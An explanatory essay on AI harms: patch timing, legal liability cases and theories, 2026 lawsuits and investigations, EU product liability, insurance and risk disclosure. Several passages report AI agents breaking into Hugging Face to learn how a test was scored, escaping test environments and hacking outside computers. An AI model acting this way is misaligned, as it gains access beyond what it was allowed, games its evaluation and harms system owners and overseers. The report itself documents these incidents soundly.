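Anthropic says it builds models that criminals can misuse because defenders need the same abilities. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote the software. New Zealand's NCSC reported in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. In November 2026 the head of the UK agency said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

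Defenders have some advantages over cyber-attackers. They can get access to the strongest models first, as in Project Glasswing, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. They can also use AI to prove that parts of a program are free of certain faults.

The main objection is that a software fix protects people only once they install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of updates. Installing them can be slow because a hospital, for example, may have to test an update before it can risk restarting its equipment. Some old devices no longer get updates.

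Suppose 1,000 organisations install a security update at a steady pace over 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit the flaw it fixes, about 333 organisations are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that to one day, about 967 are exposed, almost three times as many, even though the organisations install the update as quickly as before. To get back to 333, they would have to finish installing it in a day and a half.

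AI could therefore make software safer in the long run but cause more break-ins over the next few years. Organisations that were already slow to update are most at risk. Because the attacks the NCSC has seen exploit familiar weaknesses, prompt updates and other basic precautions should still stop many of them. Fraud and persuasion have no equivalent of a software update, so defenders have to rely more on checks such as calling back before sending money.

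## Legal liability: how a harm becomes a claim

A person harmed by an AI system may ask a court to make the provider or deployer pay. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to answer to an authority for it. An injury alone does not create that duty. The person who sues (the claimant or plaintiff) must show that the facts fit a legal theory, and each theory has its own requirements.

### What a claimant has to show

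Four theories cover most AI cases so far, though the details vary between countries and between US states.

| Theory | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant had a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm |
| Product liability | A defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm |
| Misrepresentation | The defendant carelessly or dishonestly made a false statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost out |
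| Discrimination | The defendant treated people worse because of a trait such as race or age, or used a practice that disadvantaged one group without sufficient justification |

One failure can support claims by different parties. In the invented case of the supermarket's hiring tool, a rejected applicant could sue for discrimination. The supermarket could sue the vendor for misrepresentation, because the vendor had advertised 95 percent accuracy.

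Unlike a claimant, who sues for compensation for their own loss, a regulator enforces a rule on the public's behalf, usually to obtain a penalty or a change in the company's conduct. It often does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The FTC, for example, could act against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" without showing that any customer had lost a case. Regulators can also demand documents before accusing anyone, which claimants usually cannot do.

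But a regulator can choose not to act. In April 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice unintentionally disadvantages a group. Private claimants can still bring such cases. State attorneys general, the chief lawyers of US states, fall between regulators and private claimants, since they can sue companies for penalties and for money to return to residents.

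### The Hand formula

Negligence depends on how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from a 1947 US case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

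B < P × L

A precaution that costs US$1 million and removes a 2 percent chance of US$100 million in harm is worth taking, because the expected harm is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million. A company that skips it saves $1 million by exposing other people to that expected loss.

The formula compares a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents. If a $1 million monitoring tool cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it prevents $1.5 million in expected harm. A second $1 million tool that removes the remaining 0.5 percent prevents only $500,000, so a company that buys only the first has taken reasonable care under the formula.

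The formula gives a reliable answer only if the estimate of the probability is accurate. In the first example, the precaution is worth its price if it removes a risk of more than 1 percent. A developer who estimates the risk at 0.5 percent and a claimant's expert who estimates it at 3 percent will reach opposite conclusions, and with a new kind of AI system neither has much experience to go on. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures. Juries more often hear evidence about what the company knew, what it could have done and what other companies did.

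### Foreseeability and causation

A company is usually liable in negligence only if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, though it need not have been able to predict the exact sequence of events. Whether a harm seems foreseeable therefore depends partly on how specifically the event is described. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would coordinate on a message board and break into Hugging Face to study how a test was scored, so a defendant will prefer that description. A claimant will prefer to say that models told to hack, with a way onto the internet, hacked somebody, which is much easier to foresee.

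Foreseeability also changes with time. After the incidents of 2026, a developer will struggle to persuade a court that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

Causation is often harder to prove. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's fault. Suppose the supermarket's vendor supplied the biased model, but the supermarket's own staff wrote the faulty script that loaded the applications. Either fault alone would have put the woman who deserved a 63 below the cutoff of 60, so the vendor and the supermarket could each truthfully say that she would have missed out even without its own fault. Many courts make an exception when each of two faults was enough to cause the harm, and hold both parties responsible, but she would first have to discover that there were two faults.

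Some harms that AI systems cause also happen without them. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients suffer a complication under ordinary care, and 15 in 1,000 do when a faulty system advises the doctor. The system has harmed about five of those 15, but nobody can tell which five. In an ordinary civil case, claimants must show that the fault more likely than not caused their injury, and the probability for each patient is only one in three. On the statistics alone, all 15 would lose. If the fault raised the rate to 25 in 1,000, the probability would be 60 percent and all 25 could win, including the 10 the system had not harmed.

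Better evidence about each patient would help, but the company normally holds it. A language model may answer the same question differently a second time, so a claimant often needs the original records to show what the system did.

### A chatbot's false promise: Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

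Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It said Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

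The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Moffatt had a screenshot, the false statement was about the airline's own policy, and the loss was the difference between two fares. A business that warns customers not to rely on its chatbot might have a stronger defense, since the claimant's reliance has to be reasonable. But such a warning would also make the chatbot less useful for customer service.

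### A vendor's hiring tool: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it was not the employer and made no hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that discrimination law could apply to Workday as an agent of employers, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of rejecting candidates. Otherwise, employers might avoid responsibility by leaving such decisions to a vendor's software. Her ruling let the case continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated.

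In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the case proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 must opt in to join. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, since Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screened out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

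The main dispute is now whether the applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two Workday filings from 10 November. In one, the company opposes classes that could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on.

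Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the case of anyone who offers a rejection as proof that the AI rejected them. It does not show that the tools are fair, because most applicants for most jobs fail with or without AI. To test for age bias, one would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at both groups of employers. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the case data does not include it.

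Lin will consider both questions at a hearing on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts needed to examine the software. No court has awarded any money. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

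### A chatbot as a product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had links to the company. Her claims included negligence and product liability. She alleged that the app drew her son into a sexualised and dependent relationship and lacked adequate protection for children.

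Product liability has traditionally applied to physical goods such as ladders and cars. US courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, so someone who follows bad advice in a book generally cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

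In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

The line she drew will be hard to apply. An age check is clearly a matter of design, but if a company trains a chatbot to act like a devoted romantic partner, the user encounters the harmful design only as words. The case will not resolve the question, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Her decision to let the case continue can influence other judges, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death.

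### Shared fault: Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The resulting case against Tesla led to what Stempel (2026) describes as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

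The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, which is similar to the Hand formula, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs named three missing features: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

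In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the driver's distraction was a necessary cause of the crash, but a defect could also be one. According to Expert Institute, the jury put the losses at $59 million for Benavides' parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay its share of that compensation, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

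| | Full loss | Tesla pays under the verdict | With punitive damages capped at three times compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides' death | $59 million | $19.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million | $127.7 million |
| Total | $129 million | $242.6 million | $170.3 million |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, while the appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia requested a cap that would apply if the appeal court does not overturn the verdict altogether. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes their brief, and the last column of the table shows the effect of the cap.

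The business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was overriding the car's systems by pressing the accelerator. They add that the missing features were not standard in the industry, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The last point is a good objection to the third feature. Their case against the other two is weaker, because General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. It is less certain whether either feature would have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone.

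The case also shows how much a claimant can depend on the defendant's records. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that crash data did not exist, an independent researcher then recovered it, and the trial judge penalised the company for deliberate violations.

Tesla has settled most similar cases. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in which a Model S hit a parked fire engine. The plaintiffs also alleged misrepresentation. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed them to rely on Elon Musk's public claims about the system. A car company's advertising can therefore expose it to a misrepresentation claim even if a jury might find no defect in the car.

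### The suits and investigations of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after the request and would resume only with additional safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

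Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

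Websites have often escaped such cases through Section 230, a US law that protects them from liability for what their users post. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. A chatbot's provider is in a weaker position than a social network because its own system writes the reply. The states still have to prove their claims about the product and show that the law covers them.

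The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that either company broke the law.

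The broadest case began on 12 November, when the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face intrusion and alleges that the companies cannot control their systems. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

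- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the public. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by 13 November.

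The plaintiffs face several obstacles. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The hacking allegations have the firmest factual basis because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins by their models. But the incidents at the start of the complaint do not involve Google, Meta or SpaceX. The plaintiffs also quote executives' warnings that AI could destroy humanity, which are good evidence that the executives foresaw a danger but do not show how likely it is or that developing the technology is illegal.

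Other plaintiffs object to AI companies slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow development. A company could reduce this risk by pausing on its own, as OpenAI says it did, but its rivals would catch up in the meantime.

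Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over the escape of their agents from test environments. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in a laboratory but is harder to defend for a test that reached other companies' computers. Even so, a court may have to follow the Act's wording.

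### The EU's new product liability rules

Any fine would go into public funds, not to the people or companies whose systems the agents entered. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation for individuals. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write the new rules into its own law.

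The directive imposes strict liability, which means manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defect even if they were careful. Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, counts as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, for example through an update or a missing security fix, as long as these are under their control.

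Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify. The directive would therefore cover the injuries in *Benavides*, but not Moffatt's overpriced tickets or Mobley's rejections. *Garcia* is harder to place because the directive treats software as a product but not information, so European courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is a software defect or just content.

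The biggest help for claimants concerns evidence. Someone who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

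If the claimant proves a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the example of the 15 patients, a claimant who proved that the medical system was defective could rely on the presumption about typical harm. The manufacturer would then probably cite the statistical evidence that two-thirds of the complications would have happened anyway.

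The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida court. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the third party. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million. It would not have owed the additional $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation.

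The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims, including some over discrimination, easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan still have to rely mainly on national law and existing discrimination rules.

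### Strict liability, negligence or safe harbours

The argument for negligence is that it gives a company a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, because a company that does so owes nothing for the accidents that remain. Negligence also suits cases in which several parties could have prevented the harm, since a court can compare what each did.

But under negligence law, people harmed by a company that took reasonable care get nothing. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Courts also have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which is difficult when the developer itself does not fully understand the system.

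Strict liability avoids that question. It also affects how much a company does, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a careful company earns 2 cents from each task its agent performs, its customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, and each task still causes an average of 3 cents of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the company keeps its 2 cents and profits from running more tasks, although each one does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it loses a cent per task and has to make the agent safer or stop. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a related case for strict liability and punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

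The main objection to strict liability is that it can discourage useful products. The business groups supporting Tesla say large, unpredictable verdicts would lead manufacturers to leave out safety technology. This could happen if a new technology faces a stricter rule than the one it replaces. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance and robotaxis would injure 20. If drivers pay only for the 15 injuries caused by their negligence, a strictly liable robotaxi company would pay for 20, more than the drivers did, even though it had prevented 80. The objection is weaker for an agent that introduces a new danger without replacing a worse one.

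A third option is a safe harbour, which gives a company full or partial protection from lawsuits if it meets published requirements, such as testing its models and reporting incidents. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would have protected AI developers from some claims over professionals' use of their products if the developers published certain technical information. Safe harbours make costs more predictable, and they may persuade a company to adopt precautions it would otherwise put off.

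The weakness of safe harbours is that standards go out of date. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugboat companies supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A safe harbour based on carmakers' usual practice in 2019 might have protected Tesla from liability for its checks on drivers' attention, which US regulators judged too weak in 2024.

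Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would have applied product liability to AI systems nationwide. Criminal liability normally requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which will be difficult if an agent did something its developers had tried to prevent.

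The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms outsiders. The owner of a hacked server, for example, had no contract with the developer, could not have supervised the agent and does not have its records. When a doctor or driver shares control, negligence is a better way to compare what each party did. Safe harbours would be less risky if they limited only punitive damages, because victims would still get compensation and developers would still have a reason to go beyond the published standard.

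All these rules are weaker deterrents when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a company with only $30 million is considering the $1 million precaution against a 2 percent chance of $100 million in harm. The most it can lose is $30 million, so its own expected loss is $600,000. Even under strict liability, skipping the precaution would be cheaper for the company, unless the law also required it to carry insurance or take the precaution in advance.

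## Reputational and financial loss

An AI incident can cost an organisation a lot of money even if no court orders it to pay. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, regulators may step in, insurers may raise their prices, and the company may have to recall or withdraw a product. Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, went through several of these in little over a year. California suspended its driverless permits, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. The accident was not the only reason, since GM also blamed rising costs and competition.

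The cost of a recall depends mostly on the fault, while reputational loss depends on what people hear about it. A company can therefore lose customers it never harmed. These losses are hard to measure because companies rarely publish which customers left or why.

### What organisations do after an incident

The broadest evidence on withdrawals and official action comes from news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses reported in each article and sorted them into 32 types. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more, so the table covers the remaining 6,893. Each range shows the lowest and highest figures among the three collections, and an entry can count in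 several rows.

| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments, including new lawsuits | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Disabling, withdrawing or restricting the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial, or refusal to act | 3–4% |

Courts and police appear in only about 24 percent of these entries, so most of the incidents led to no reported lawsuit or prosecution. A regulator can still stop a company from serving its customers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it later that spring, after fixing several of the problems. Other companies suspend their use of AI without an order, as the owner of the technology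 site CNET did when it paused AI-written articles after readers learned of errors in them. CNET eventually corrected more than half of the AI-written articles it had published.

Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because journalists report on companies that publicly reject blame but rarely on those that stay silent. Outsiders also rarely see repairs made inside a company, while lawsuits and fines are public. Some of the responses were only promises, and the articles do not show whether the companies kept them.

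To check the sorting, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. Both people chose 66 percent of the labels that either of them used. By the same measure, the model's labels matched one person's at 76 percent and the other's at 81 percent, so the model seems about as consistent as a human reader. But all three used the category names without their definitions, so they may have made the same mistakes.

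Popchanovska and colleagues did not estimate what the responses cost. Some evidence on costs comes from US banks, whose supervisors collect data on operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes and broken systems. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) found that large US banking groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets. Fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures accounted for most of the effect, and both severe losses and small, frequent ones contributed. AI may not have caused all of the additional losses. They measured investment by counting staff with AI skills, and a bank with a growing fraud problem has a good reason to hire such people.

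### How share prices react

Investors often react before anyone knows what an incident will cost. In February 2023 a promotional video for Bard, Google's chatbot, included a false claim about which telescope had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Popchanovska and colleagues report that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by up to 9 percent in a day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. The error alone is unlikely to explain a loss that large. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have taken the error as a sign that Google was falling behind. By May the shares were above their price before the fall.

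Economists use event studies to separate the effect of an incident from other movements in the market. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain the usual method. An expert estimates from past data how a company's shares move with the market and with its industry, and uses this to predict their return on the day of the event. The rest of the movement is the abnormal return:

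Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return + c × industry return)

Suppose a is zero, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. On the day of an incident the market falls 1 percent and the industry 2 percent, so the predicted return is −1.8 percent. If the shares fall 5.8 percent, the abnormal return is −4 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a $400 million loss for shareholders.

This calculation is inaccurate if the incident also moves rivals' share prices. If investors start to doubt every company's AI, rivals' shares fall too, which lowers the prediction and understates the loss. The calculation overstates the loss if investors expect rivals to win the company's customers, because rivals' shares then rise.

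Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and later failures did more damage than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of harm, since a biased system can seriously harm the people it assesses while costing shareholders relatively little.

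Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04 percent after AI incidents, but they studied only five US firms. With so few firms, one large loss could account for most of the average. For example, four losses of 6 percent and one of 81 percent would average 21 percent. The effect on the rest of the financial industry was 0.13 percent over three days. The five firms also had lower operating cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without incidents. Lost customers could explain this, but firms already in trouble might also have been more likely to have an incident.

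Tianqi Jiang and three other researchers found, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they read the warning, in which case some of the loss came earlier. Company size may also explain the result, because large companies may disclose more, and Song and colleagues found that large companies lose less anyway. Separating these explanations would require comparing companies of similar size and checking whether the warning itself lowered the share price.

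### Why AI losses are hard to insure

Insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a regular payment, but only if an insurer will take the risk. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the US public for the first time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning that a catastrophic incident with advanced AI could harm the public and cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes another warning, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk, since investors can sue over misleading omissions, so these warnings are not forecasts.

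Insurers' capacity to pay claims is a problem because AI failures can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It should expect 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, $20 million will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that has a 1 percent chance each year of affecting them all. The expected claims are still $10 million a year, but in a year when the fault occurs they reach $1 billion, and the insurer needs access to that much money to pay them. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $80 million a year. Each customer would have to pay about $90,000 a year, compared with about $12,000 when failures are independent.

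Real portfolios lie somewhere between these cases, because companies use different models in different ways. Insurers can also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which spreads a loss over more firms and countries. This works well for storms, which rarely hit Florida and Japan in the same week, but less well for a model that businesses use in both places. A government could promise to cover the largest losses, as the US does for terrorism, though taxpayers would then carry a risk that AI companies had created.

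Insurers also have limited expertise in pricing AI risk. They normally set prices using past claims, but a company may replace its model several times a year, and the old model's record is of little use in predicting how the next one will perform.

Many older policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for failures it did not consider when setting the premium. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers sell dedicated cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured vendors' promises about their models' performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. Such policies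 work best when a vendor can promise a specific number, such as an error rate. They can also give customers some protection against overstated capability, because the insurer has a reason to test the vendor's claim before covering it.

Insurance can also fall short in ordinary disputes. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also disclosed rising costs for the insurance that protects directors and officers from lawsuits, and it has given indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses) with no upper limit. An indemnity makes a product safer to buy by moving the customer's risk to the provider, whose own insurance may have a limit.

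### Which incidents appear in company filings

Companies listed on US markets must regularly tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these warnings match the incidents the companies are involved in.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and identified who had provided or deployed the AI system in each. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident, and sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security flaws and false information. They excluded most incidents because no company that files with the SEC, the US agency that protects investors, was involved. For the 1,901 incidents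 with company filings both before and after, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings before and after the incident included a risk of that type. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but neither filing included a matching risk.

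Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They covered only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and the concentration of power. The share of system failures that companies left out fell from 61 percent in 2016–19 to 19 percent in 2024–26. For harms to society, it was 99 percent before 2024 and is still 96 percent.

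Companies that disclose many types of risk will have warned of some incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. An earlier warning matched 54 percent of system failures in the shuffled data and 62 percent in the real data. For harms to society, the figures were 29 percent and 1 percent. Broad disclosure could therefore explain most of the matches for system failures, but chance cannot explain why almost no harms to society matched an earlier warning.

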